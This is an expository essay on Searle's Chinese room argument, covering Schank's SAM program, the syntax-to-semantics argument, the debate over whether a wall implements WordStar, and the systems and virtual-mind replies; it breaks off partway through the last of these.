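# Searle's Chinese room argument and whether understanding requires conscious experience

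## What is the Chinese room, and what was it meant to refute?

The Chinese room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for handling Chinese characters. The rules are so good that people outside mistake his written answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands nothing he reads or writes. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding. He published the argument in 1980 in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, together with comments from 27 researchers and his replies to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it is probably the most widely discussed philosophical argument in cognitive science to appear since Alan Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence in 1950.

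In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used the Chinese room to argue against what he called "strong AI", the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states, and that the program therefore explains how people understand. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers only as tools for studying the mind. A psychologist who writes a program to see whether a theory of memory predicts the mistakes people make is doing weak AI. If she also claims that the program itself remembers, and that people remember by doing what it does, she is endorsing strong AI.

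### The restaurant program

Searle took as his example the work of Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale who was building programs that answered questions about short stories. Stories are difficult because they leave so much out. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, any reader will say no, although the story doesn't include this. In a second version, the man is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. The reader will now say that he ate it, although this is also left unstated.

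Schank and the social psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people fill such gaps from "scripts", stored knowledge of how familiar situations usually go. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of university teaching slides, gives a restaurant script: go to a restaurant, be seated, read the menu, order, eat, pay, leave. The Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) turned each sentence of a story into a formal representation, matched it to an event in the script, and then added the scripted events that the storyteller had skipped. This produced a causal chain in which each event made the next one possible.

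Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* shows what this made possible. In her sample story, a hostess seats John and gives him a menu, he orders lobster, the food comes quickly, and he leaves a large tip and goes. SAM printed "Lobster" when asked what John ate and "John" when asked who paid the bill, though the story mentions neither eating nor paying. It answered some why-questions with a different lookup, using a fixed order of goals for a restaurant visit. When asked why the hostess gave John a menu, it found the next goal after getting a menu and printed that he could then order.

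A script with a single path would have every customer eat whatever he ordered, so it could not account for the burnt hamburger. Lehnert explains that the restaurant script also had alternative paths for problems such as a shortage of tables. SAM presumably used a path like this to process another burnt-hamburger story. Its output, reproduced in the slides, gives the reasons that John did not eat because the hamburger was overdone and did not pay because he was angry and left.

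SAM produced these answers from very little information. In *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs*, a later memoir, Lehnert recalls that in 1975 the program had one script and a vocabulary just large enough for its two or three stories. Its only information about hamburgers and lobsters was a label marking them as food. The Yale group presented SAM as a prototype and, she insists, never meant to mislead anyone about its limits.

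Searle wrote that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's programs and that it applied equally to any program meant to simulate a human mental ability. Giving SAM a richer script or a larger vocabulary would therefore not answer him.

Whether Schank believed in strong AI is less clear. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, wrote that SAM could use scripts "to understand", which leaves open how much they meant by the word. Searle said in a note that he was not attributing the two claims of strong AI to Schank. He instead cited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, for a plain statement of the view. By his report, they had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as that of human beings.

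### The man in the room

Searle tests a theory of the mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. So he imagines himself in the computer's place, alone in a locked room, where people outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing. He cannot read it, and he is not even sure he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles.

A second batch of Chinese arrives, this time with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English instructions, which tell him how to connect its characters with the first two batches and which characters to hand back in reply. At every step he identifies the characters only by their shapes.

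Unknown to the man, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call what he hands back "answers to the questions" and the English rules "the program". These names come from Schank's work at Yale, and the man has on paper everything that Schank's program has to work with.

The same people also give him stories in English, with English questions that he answers as any native speaker would. Searle then supposes that the programmers become so skilled at writing rules, and he at following them, that his Chinese answers are indistinguishable from a native Chinese speaker's. The two sets of answers are equally good to someone reading them outside the room. But he knows that the English story is about a man and a hamburger, while he knows only which shapes follow which in the Chinese one.

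Shorter retellings usually drop the English stories. Searle's own 1999 version reduces the scene to boxes of symbols, a book of instructions, and questions going in and answers coming out. Van Gulick (1998), in *Chinese room argument*, replaces the questions about a story with a conversation on slips of paper. Both versions are easier to remember, but they lose the comparison between English and Chinese. In that comparison, the person and the quality of the answers stay the same while the understanding changes, so a reader who accepts the description has to look for the difference in understanding somewhere other than in the answers.

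The argument also challenges the Turing test. Turing proposed that if a computer can pass for a human being in a typed conversation, we should count it as intelligent. The man in the room passes this test in both English and Chinese, but according to Searle he understands only English.

### What Searle claims, and what he allows

Searle writes that the computer's understanding "is zero", rather than partial or incomplete. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, follows them less well in French and even less well in German, and doesn't understand them at all in Chinese. But he thinks the computer understands no more than his car or his adding machine does. When people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, Searle regards this as a harmless metaphor, which comes naturally because we build tools to serve our own purposes.

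Searle is more guarded about the second half of strong AI, the claim that the program explains human understanding. If a man can run the program without understanding, then the program is not sufficient for understanding. It might still be part of human understanding, and Searle concedes that he has not shown otherwise. He says only that nobody has given a reason to believe it. So even if he is right about the room, he has shown only that the explanatory claim is unsupported, not that it is false.

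Searle also denies less than readers sometimes suppose. He rejects the idea that something could understand *solely* because it runs the right program, but he thinks it obvious that a machine can think, since our brains are machines and we think. A machine built by people could think too, he says, if it had neurons sufficiently like ours, perhaps with quite different chemistry. Martians might have minds and brains made of some other stuff, and he treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could run on something other than chlorophyll. He even agrees that a digital computer could think, in the trivial sense that anything one can correctly describe as running a program is a digital computer, and one can describe a brain that way. He holds that brains produce understanding through their particular causal powers, and that another machine would need powers equal to those.

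### The terms of the dispute

Searle rejects this view because he thinks a program has "only a syntax but no semantics". Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by form alone. "When you see squiggle squiggle, write squoggle squoggle" is a syntactic rule, and you can follow it perfectly without knowing what either string means. Semantics is what symbols or mental states mean or are about. For example, the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Searle gives the example of a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals?". In his view, the computer doesn't know that "4" means 4, or that it means anything.

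Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A belief that it is raining is intentional because it is about the weather, whereas a vague anxiety about nothing in particular is not. Searle's main thesis is that running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. The man in the room does have intentional states, such as beliefs about his rule book and the shapes on the paper, but he has no thought that the Chinese story is about a restaurant.

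Strong AI draws on functionalism, a broader theory of mind which holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever material plays that role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states on this view to doorstops, which are defined by what they do. For a functionalist, pain might be the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing and a wish for it to end, so a creature without neurons could be in pain. Computationalism is the form of functionalism that takes the relevant roles to be computational. A computationalist would say that following the hamburger story consists in carrying out the right operations on representations of orders, meals and bills. It should then make no difference whether the operations are carried out by neurons, silicon chips or even buckets of water, from which one could in principle build a computer.

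Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state such as tasting burnt meat. The man in the room is conscious the whole time. He can be bored and can see the characters in front of him, so a general lack of experience can't explain why he doesn't understand Chinese. Searle's 1980 argument is about understanding and intentionality. Thirty years later he described it as having shown that running a program is not sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness. Someone might hold that a program could produce understanding without any experience.

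### Precursors

Searle's Chinese room had precursors in the work of Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) and Alan Turing. Leibniz imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz was arguing that perception has no mechanical explanation, so his conclusion covers brains as well. Turing introduced an operator who needn't understand the task in 1948, when he described a "paper machine" for chess in which a person who may not know the game carries out written instructions by hand. He didn't use the example to refute anything, and he expected electronic computers to hold conversations before long.

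The closest forerunner in spirit is a Soviet science-fiction story. In *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), 1,400 young mathematicians sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for hours without knowing why. The next day their professor reveals that they have acted as the parts of a computer and translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them speaks. He takes this as proof that machines do not think. One participant objects that no single neuron thinks either, and that a thought is the joint product of many. The professor dismisses this with a joke, but the objection is much stronger than he allows. Searle later faced it in the reply that the whole system understands even if the man does not.

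Two years before Searle's paper, Block (1978) imagined a whole nation acting as a brain in *The China Brain*, an excerpt from his article "Troubles with Functionalism". A billion people with two-way radios control an artificial body for an hour by playing the functional roles of the states in one human mind. Block was arguing against functionalism in general, and his main worry was experience. He doubted that there would be anything it is like to be this system, even though it matched a person's functional organisation exactly. Searle's thought experiment needs only one person, who does all the work himself and can report first-hand that he does not understand Chinese.

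## Does Searle's conclusion follow from his premises?

Searle made two arguments against strong AI that are easy to confuse. In 1980 he used the man in the room as a counterexample. In his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science* he argued from general premises about programs and minds, and used the room only to support one of those premises. Either argument could fail without the other failing, so it helps to check them separately.

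### The man as a counterexample

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the first argument as a reductio, which refutes a claim by drawing something false from it:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

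The conclusion follows if the second premise covers every program. Nobody has shown Searle the program that strong AI promises, so he can't test whether following it would make him understand Chinese. He therefore has to claim that no program would, and he does, writing that he can have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. If a supporter of strong AI objects that he picked a bad program, Searle can ask for a better one and follow that instead.

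The possibility that a man could run the program without understanding Chinese counts against strong AI only because strong AI is also a claim about possible cases. It holds that the program would be enough for understanding in anything that ran it. If the claim covered only actual cases, a merely possible man wouldn't refute it, just as the claim that everyone now in a building speaks French isn't refuted because someone who speaks no French could walk in.

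The claim that the right computation suffices for a mind varies in strength depending on who makes it. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996) notes in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that the computation might suffice as a matter of logic, or only as a matter of natural law. A coherent story about a man who runs the program without understanding is enough to refute the logical version, but to refute the natural-law version, Searle needs the man to lack understanding in a world with our laws of nature. The man would need far more time and paper than any real person has, but nothing in the story requires different physics. The two sides disagree about whether he would lack understanding under our physics.

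The reductio also proves less than Searle sometimes claims. If someone takes piano lessons and still can't play, the lessons are not enough by themselves, but other people who took them may play well. Similarly, the man's case shows at most that running the program is not enough for understanding. Searle also concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing at all, which requires the further premise that the computer "has nothing more than I have". This is fair if he means that the program gives the computer nothing that it doesn't give the man. But the computer also has its own circuits, and Searle leaves open which materials can produce understanding, so his claim that the computer understands nothing needs further support.

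The second premise also has a weakness, because it assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing that runs the program does. The most common reply to Searle denies this.

### The argument from syntax to semantics

The 1984 argument has no man in it:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
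4. Therefore programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

The argument is valid as long as "program" and "syntax" keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose that having the right program were enough for having a mind. Minds have contents, so the program would be enough for contents. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would be enough for contents, which contradicts the third premise.

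Few people dispute the second premise in its ordinary sense, so the argument depends mostly on the third. Searle sometimes supports it with the story of the room. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes him as saying that the story is there "simply to remind us" that the man has all the syntax anyone can give him and doesn't get the semantics from it. Elsewhere Searle treats the premise as needing no story. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he called it a "simple logical truth".

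*Searle*, a set of teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, argues that the same syntax allows any number of interpretations. Suppose a rule for tally marks says to write two strings side by side as a single string. Given || and |||, the rule produces |||||. You can read this as 2 + 3 = 5. But if each string stands for two raised to the number of marks, the same result means 4 × 8 = 32. The rule doesn't favour addition over multiplication, so it can't determine what the marks are about.

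If the premise rests on the room, it is open to every doubt about the room, and the 1984 argument gives no independent reason to reject strong AI. If the premise rests on logic, it is much safer but covers less. The tally marks do nothing until someone writes them, and the logical point concerns symbols considered apart from any machine that handles them.

The philosopher Georges Rey made a related objection in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argued that the symbols in a computation can have a meaning, and usually do, even though the rules for handling them don't mention it. A librarian who shelves books by height follows a rule that ignores their contents, but the books are still about things. Searle would answer that books get their meaning from the people who write and read them. Rey thinks symbols in a machine can get theirs from their causal relations to one another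 and to the world. That theory of meaning needs its own defense, but his objection to the premise doesn't depend on it, because a description can leave out meaning without showing that the thing described has none.

### From the program to the machine that runs it

A program lying on a shelf can't add 2 and 2, as Dennett points out. If "programs by themselves" means programs that nobody is running, then Searle's conclusion is true, but no one in AI would disagree with it. Dennett takes Searle to mean something stronger, that no running program produces a mind purely because it is that program. The first premise then has to say that even when a machine runs a program, the program contributes only formal properties.

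The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chalmers's parody of this step: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The premises match Searle's one by one, but the conclusion is plainly false, because people make cakes by following recipes. The mistake is to treat the baking as if it had only the properties of the printed recipe. The printed recipe isn't crumbly, but a cook who follows it turns butter and flour into something that is. Similarly, a program isn't a physical process, but it determines which physical changes in the machine lead to which others.

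So "programs are formal" doesn't entail that running programs have only formal properties. The parody is weaker as a comparison between cakes and minds, because a recipe names its ingredients. Following the same steps with sand would not produce a cake. A program names no ingredients, and Searle stresses this difference. He says we classify carburettors by their physical effects, so nobody claims that you can make one out of pigeons. But we classify computers by a pattern of 0s and 1s, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn did write that suitably trained pigeons could carry out a computation.

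Searle's main answer is that a running program "has no causal powers other than those of the implementing medium". On this view, if a computer did understand Chinese, it would do so because of the causal powers of its silicon, and another machine could run the same program without having those powers.

Searle must be right in the sense that a program is not an extra force that pushes electrons around. But what a medium can do depends on how its parts are arranged, and programming rearranges them. The same key on the same computer can delete a line in one text editor and type a letter in another. Searle discusses a similar case and accepts that we can explain what happened by naming the editor. He thinks such an explanation partly refers to the programmer's intentions, as when we explain why a book opens with a remark about happy families by saying that it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. This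 is hard to accept for a computer, because the pattern stored in the machine would still determine what the key does even if everyone who had heard of the editor died.

Dennett describes programming as "reorganizing the conditional dependencies of the transitions" between an object's states, and he thinks this reorganizing could give something a mind. He agrees that hardware also matters, but only because it has to be fast enough. Of two machines running the same program, one might be a million times slower and therefore unable to guide a body through the world.

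The disagreement is then about what kind of property understanding is. Some properties carry over to any machine with the same organisation. For example, a chess program will choose the same moves on a laptop as on a roomful of valves. Other properties don't carry over, which is why a computer simulation of a hurricane doesn't make anything wet. The right program could be enough for understanding if understanding is like choosing chess moves, but not if it is like being wet. Searle treats understanding as the second kind of property, but his three premises give no reason to do so.

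Dennett also objects to the word "purely" in the first premise. He argues that without a machine language that fixes what each instruction does, a program is only a pattern of marks, "as inert as wallpaper". The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar point from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, who wrote in 1988 that a program's built-in consequences for what a machine does give it a "toehold in semantics". This is true, but a machine language fixes only which operation an instruction triggers. The man in the room already knows which operations to carry out, and he still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.

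### A wall that runs WordStar

Around 1990 Searle produced a new argument that would close this gap if it worked. He argued that a machine runs a program only in the sense that somebody chooses to describe it that way, so running a program is not a real feature of the machine and could hardly give it a mind. Searle said that he should have seen this ten years earlier. He had presented the Chinese room as showing that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now added that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

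Searle starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation, in which a machine reads and rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer has voltages that engineers treat as 0s and 1s, rather than a tape with digits written on it. Ned Block describes a circuit in which 4 volts and 7 volts represent the two digits, and adds that cats, mice and cheese could do the same job. All that seems to matter is that we can treat something as a 0 or a 1.

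The philosopher Preston separates two conclusions that Searle draws from this. One is that computation is trivial, because anything computes anything. Searle says the molecules in the wall behind him surely move in some pattern that matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. So the wall is running WordStar, and if it is big enough it is running every other program too. The other conclusion is that computation depends on an observer. We might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs, but they don't function as chairs until someone uses them that way, and Searle thinks the same is true of symbols. He concludes that "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, so it isn't even false.

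If the first conclusion is right, strong AI has a serious problem. The view would imply that any large enough wall understands Chinese, because the wall would be running the program for understanding Chinese.

Searle doesn't work out the mapping between the wall and the program, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a detailed construction in 1988, which Chalmers reconstructs. Take, for example, a machine with two states, A and B, that switches from each to the other, so a short run goes A, B, A. Heat and radiation keep changing a wall slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Over three minutes, we can call the wall's condition p1 during the first minute, p2 during the second and p3 during the third. We then stipulate that being in state A means being in "p1 or p3", and being in state B means being in p2.

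| Minute | Condition of the wall | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p1 | A |
| 2 | p2 | B |
| 3 | p3 | A |

The wall has now gone through A, B, A. The same method works for a run of any length if you join enough physical states with "or". On the simple mapping account, the wall has therefore performed the computation. Schweizer, who defends this account, says that a physical system performs a computation if you can map its states onto the computation's states so that the physical transitions reflect the formal ones. He likes it because it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation.

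### What a computer has and a wall lacks

The table is suspicious because you can't fill in its last column unless you already know that the machine goes A, B, A. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that a list of consecutive whole numbers would do just as well as the wall, since one can pair step 1 with the number 1, step 2 with 2, and so on. The mapping only lists steps that somebody has worked out some other way, so you couldn't use the wall to find out whether the man ate the hamburger.

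Chalmers gives a more exact diagnosis, which is that the table covers only what the wall did on one occasion, while a program also specifies what would happen on others. He argues that a system implements a machine only if every transition in the machine's rules has a matching causal fact about the system. For a transition from A to B, being in a state that counts as A would have to cause the system to move into a state that counts as B, however it had reached the first state. The wall fails this test in two ways. If someone had opened a window during the first minute, the wall might have ended up in a condition that isn't p2 and isn't in the table, so even the step from A to B depended on the circumstances of that afternoon. And if the machine has other states that never came up, nothing in the wall corresponds to them.

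The second failure is easier to see if the machine has a button. Suppose the machine stays in A when someone presses the button and moves to B otherwise, and that a tap on the wall counts as a press. Nobody tapped the wall during the three minutes, so the table doesn't show what a tap would have done. In a real two-state device, the wiring determines what a press would do, even if nobody ever presses the button.

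Block and the philosopher John Haugeland gave similar answers in 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Block complained that Searle ignores counterfactuals, meaning what the system would have done in other circumstances, and he denied that being a computer is only a matter of interpretation. Haugeland added that a computer must be able to reliably write its symbols and later read them back. The molecules that are supposed to be the letter "h" in the wall's copy of WordStar drift off a moment later, and the wall has no process for finding that "h" again.

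However, Chalmers shows, against his own side, that requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough. Suppose the wall contains a clock, meaning a part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays wherever someone sets it (perhaps a scratch on the surface). The clock readings at the present dial setting can stand for the steps the machine actually takes, and the readings at other settings can stand for states that never came up. All the required counterfactuals are then true, so the wall implements every machine of this kind that takes no input.

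Adding inputs helps only partly. Imagine one device that prints 0 whatever number you give it, and another that checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. They behave identically, though only the second seems to do any arithmetic. Chalmers proves that if you give the first device a dial and a recorder for its inputs, it meets the conditions for implementing the second. If minds depended on this kind of computation, any two systems that had a dial and a recorder and behaved the same way would have the same mind.

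Chalmers's solution is to describe the machine's total state as a list of parts, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], like the cells of a computer's memory, instead of giving it a single label such as A. He calls a machine described this way a combinatorial state automaton. For a physical system to implement one, each part must correspond to a separate region of the system, and each region must change as the program requires for every combination of states the regions could be in. Engineers build computer chips to meet this condition, so if you change the contents of one memory cell, the other parts respond as the program requires. A wall has many regions, but there is no reason to expect them to affect one another as WordStar requires.

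One can still contrive a mapping, but only with an enormous system. Each part has to carry a complete record of every other part so that whoever writes the mapping can tell all the cases apart. With three parts, the system triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original size, and it soon outgrows the known universe. Chalmers admits that such a system would satisfy his definition but shouldn't. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each kind of transition, but he leaves the details open. He also worries that his condition is too strict in another respect, because computers with virtual memory move the same item between physical locations. His account is unfinished, but it is good enough to exclude Searle's wall.

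Searle partly anticipated this objection. He allowed that under a tighter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations among a program's states, the wall would probably not count as running WordStar. He thought this wouldn't help, because a physical state would still be a computational state only relative to someone who assigned it that role. So his case doesn't depend on the wall, and his critics also have to answer the claim about observers.

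Their best answer is that the observer chooses what a system's physical states stand for, but not how those states depend on one another. Take a circuit whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1, the circuit computes "and". If low voltage stands for 1, the same circuit computes "or", since its output is low whenever at least one input is low. An engineer can use either labelling, but a faulty circuit won't fit either description. Chalmers accepts observer-relativity in this weak sense. He holds that most physical systems implement several computations and that we choose which one to talk about, but that whether a system implements a given computation is an objective matter.

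Searle's inference also has a gap, which Rey pointed out. Even if physics doesn't define "symbol", it doesn't follow that symbols exist only for observers. Physics doesn't define "pump" either, and Searle himself says that hearts intrinsically pump blood.

A supporter of strong AI who gives this answer relies on causal organisation and treats symbols as a convenient way to describe it. The claim that syntax is not sufficient for semantics then doesn't directly contradict their position, because they no longer claim that meaning comes from syntax alone. Searle would need to show that causal organisation isn't sufficient either, and neither the 1984 premises nor the wall example shows this.

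One remaining difficulty for Chalmers is that a single system may implement several complex computations at once. He accepts that there could then be two minds in one piece of matter, and he says the same about the Chinese room. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that such cases undermine the thesis that the right computation is sufficient for a mind.

The other difficulty concerns counterfactuals. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) gives up the claim that every physical system implements every machine. He defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, any physical system goes through the same series of states as a machine running a program. This matters if only what actually happens can affect the mind. Chalmers mentions a worry of this kind from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. If you block a connection in an idle part of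 a system, you change what the system would have done but not what it actually does. It is hard to believe that this could switch off a conscious experience.

The worry is serious for experience, but much less so for understanding. Someone who follows the burnt-hamburger story would have answered differently if the customer had been pleased and left a large tip. If she would have said "no, he didn't eat it" whatever the story, we would have good reason to think she hadn't understood it. We ordinarily judge understanding partly by what a person would have said in other cases, so it is no surprise that a computational account of understanding includes this too.

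### A restatement from 2026

The argument about observers has returned in the debate over conscious AI. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, argues that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process but a "mapmaker-dependent description". Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously. According to Lerchner, they become symbols only when an agent who already has experiences divides them into a finite alphabet of meaningful states. Lerchner concludes that experience can't be a product of symbol manipulation, since symbol manipulation presupposes it.

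Lerchner writes about consciousness rather than understanding, but like Searle, he doesn't claim that only living things can have minds. Lerchner says that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution, not its syntax.

*Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, credits Lerchner with some clarifying concepts but argues that biological brains aren't magical, so it is absurd to suppose that a conscious artificial system is impossible. This doesn't answer Lerchner's argument, because he doesn't claim that brains are magical.

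Chalmers's reply to Searle's wall example answers Lerchner's argument more directly. An engineer decides where to draw the line between a 0 and a 1, and she could have drawn it elsewhere. But once she has drawn it, whether the chip follows the program across all the inputs it might receive is a fact about the chip. Lerchner could still insist that experience depends on what a system is made of and not on how its states depend on one another. He would need a separate argument for that, because the engineer's freedom to choose her labels doesn't support it.

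## Could something other than the man in the room understand Chinese?

The most common objection to Searle's counterexample, the systems reply, is that something other than the man might understand Chinese. Its supporters agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored batches of characters. They believe the whole system understands the story. Searle reports hearing this reply at Berkeley, where he taught.

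According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processor, the chip that carries out instructions one after another. When a laptop plays chess, its memory holds the position of the pieces and the rules for choosing a move, and nobody expects the processor alone to know the game. Margaret Boden made a related point about people. We say that a person, not her brain, understands English, and that her brain makes this possible.

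*Block's Reply*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, presents an analogy from Ned Block. If Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it doesn't follow that his company never has. Similarly, if Bill doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that a system that includes him doesn't either.

### Memorising the room

Searle answers by putting the whole system inside the man. Suppose he memorises the rule book and all the stored characters, does every calculation in his head, and works outdoors. He still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that the system can't understand Chinese if the man doesn't, because it is "just a part of him".

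Searle's answer that the man could memorize the rules is a good one to anyone who thought it mattered that they were on paper. It would be odd if understanding existed while the rules were in a book and vanished when the man learned them by heart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Searle's answer to a later argument by Andy Clark and David Chalmers about Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook. If the notebook can serve as Otto's memory, then moving a notebook's contents into someone's head should arguably give him whatever he and the notebook had together.

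But Otto uses his notebook for his own purposes, such as looking up an address because he wants to go there. The man who has memorised the rules can't use his Chinese like this. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, two of the commentators on Searle's paper, pointed out that if someone told him in Chinese that his house was on fire, he wouldn't run home. The rules have no connection with his own beliefs and wishes, so memorising them doesn't give him the kind of access that Otto has to the address.

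Searle's step from the man to the system therefore needs an unstated principle that if part of a person understands something, the person understands it too. Inferences of this form often fail. For example, the fact that a man's heart weighs less than a kilogram doesn't mean that the man does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection from Jack Copeland that uses an example closer to thinking. People can catch a cricket ball because modules in their brains solve tensor equations, which most of them have never studied. Copeland argues that something inside Searle's head might likewise understand Chinese even though Searle doesn't.

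Searle could deny that the modules really solve equations. He might say that they do so only in our description of them, just as the automatic door "knows" when to open. This would remove Copeland's example, but Searle would still need a reason to think that understanding must pass from a part to the person when so many other properties don't.

One possible reason to doubt that anything else understands Chinese is that the man would notice. We can usually tell whether we have understood a sentence, and it seems strange that a mind could depend on your thoughts without your knowing. Sloman and Croucher objected that Searle assumes the man is the final authority on this. The man knows only that he is applying rules to shapes. He couldn't tell what a stranger was thinking from a complete account of the electrical and chemical events in the stranger's brain. Likewise, he may not be able to tell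 from the steps in the rule book whether anything understands Chinese.

### Two subsystems and a stomach

Searle also considers a version of the reply in which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He answers that the two are not even remotely alike, since the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". This accurately describes what the man knows about his work, but Searle gives no separate evidence that the Chinese subsystem knows nothing more, which is the point in dispute.

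Searle then accuses his opponents of assuming what they need to prove. He thinks their only reason for saying that the Chinese subsystem understands is that it gives the right answers, and he designed the room to show that right answers aren't enough. Some of his critics do make this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who only reasserts the Turing test when he writes that if a system displays the apparent capacity to understand Chinese, "it would have to, indeed, understand Chinese".

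However, a supporter of strong AI can answer Searle by showing that he hasn't ruled out understanding elsewhere in the system. She doesn't have to prove that the system understands, because he is the one who claims to have refuted her view with a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Shaffer drew a similar distinction in 2009. Shaffer agreed that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but argued that a version about possibility succeeds, because there are possible worlds where understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. This answers the claim that such understanding is logically impossible, but it doesn't show that it happens in our world.

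Searle also objects that the reply implies that absurd things understand. At some level of description, he says, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If having inputs, outputs and a program in between is enough for understanding, then the stomach understands, and so do the heart and the liver. Searle doesn't think it helps to say that the stomach takes in food while the Chinese subsystem takes in information, because the man gets no information from the characters, and if programmers can interpret characters as questions, they can interpret meals as questions too.

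But supporters of strong AI hold that the right program produces understanding, not that every program does, and a stomach doesn't run the right program. You could decide that a bowl of rice means "Did the man eat the hamburger?" and that one level of acid means "yes" and another "no". The acid would then have to settle at the "yes" level whenever the earlier meals stood for a story about a satisfied customer who left a large tip. There is no reason to expect a stomach to do this. It fails for the same reason that Searle's wall fails to run WordStar: its states don't depend on one another as the program requires.

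The charge is more serious for anyone who agrees with John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. Searle quotes him as writing that even machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". If this were literally true, Searle says, strong AI could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. A supporter of the systems reply can reject McCarthy's claim about thermostats, but she must then say which programs produce understanding, and why. If she says that they are the ones that converse as people do, she is relying on the standard that Searle disputes.

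### A second mind in the same head

The systems reply makes it awkward to identify who understands Chinese. In the original story, the system is a man with a pile of papers, and it sounds strange to say that this combination has thoughts about hamburgers. Once the man has memorised everything, the system seems to be the man himself. Supporters of the virtual mind reply avoid both problems by saying that the running program might create a new subject, distinct from both the man and the whole system.

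The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to comments by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and by Sloman and Croucher, both published with Searle's paper. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, explains the idea using Robert Louis Stevenson's story of Jekyll and Hyde, calling the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided that he meets certain other conditions for understanding. Stevenson's characters take turns with one body, whereas McCarthy's Jekyll can think only while Hyde is working.

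The word "virtual" comes from computing. A laptop can run a program that imitates a 1980s games console, and the imitated console is a virtual machine. It has far less memory than the laptop and can freeze while the laptop keeps working normally, so what is true of the laptop isn't always true of the console. Yet you can play games on the console, and what happens in them depends on how it works. Supporters of the reply think a mind could be related to the man in the room in roughly this way.

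In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*, Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) debated by email whether something other than the man in the room could understand Chinese. The computer scientist Donald Perlis argued that something could. Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, he said, and that mind could produce a second one by doing the low-level work that neurons ordinarily do.

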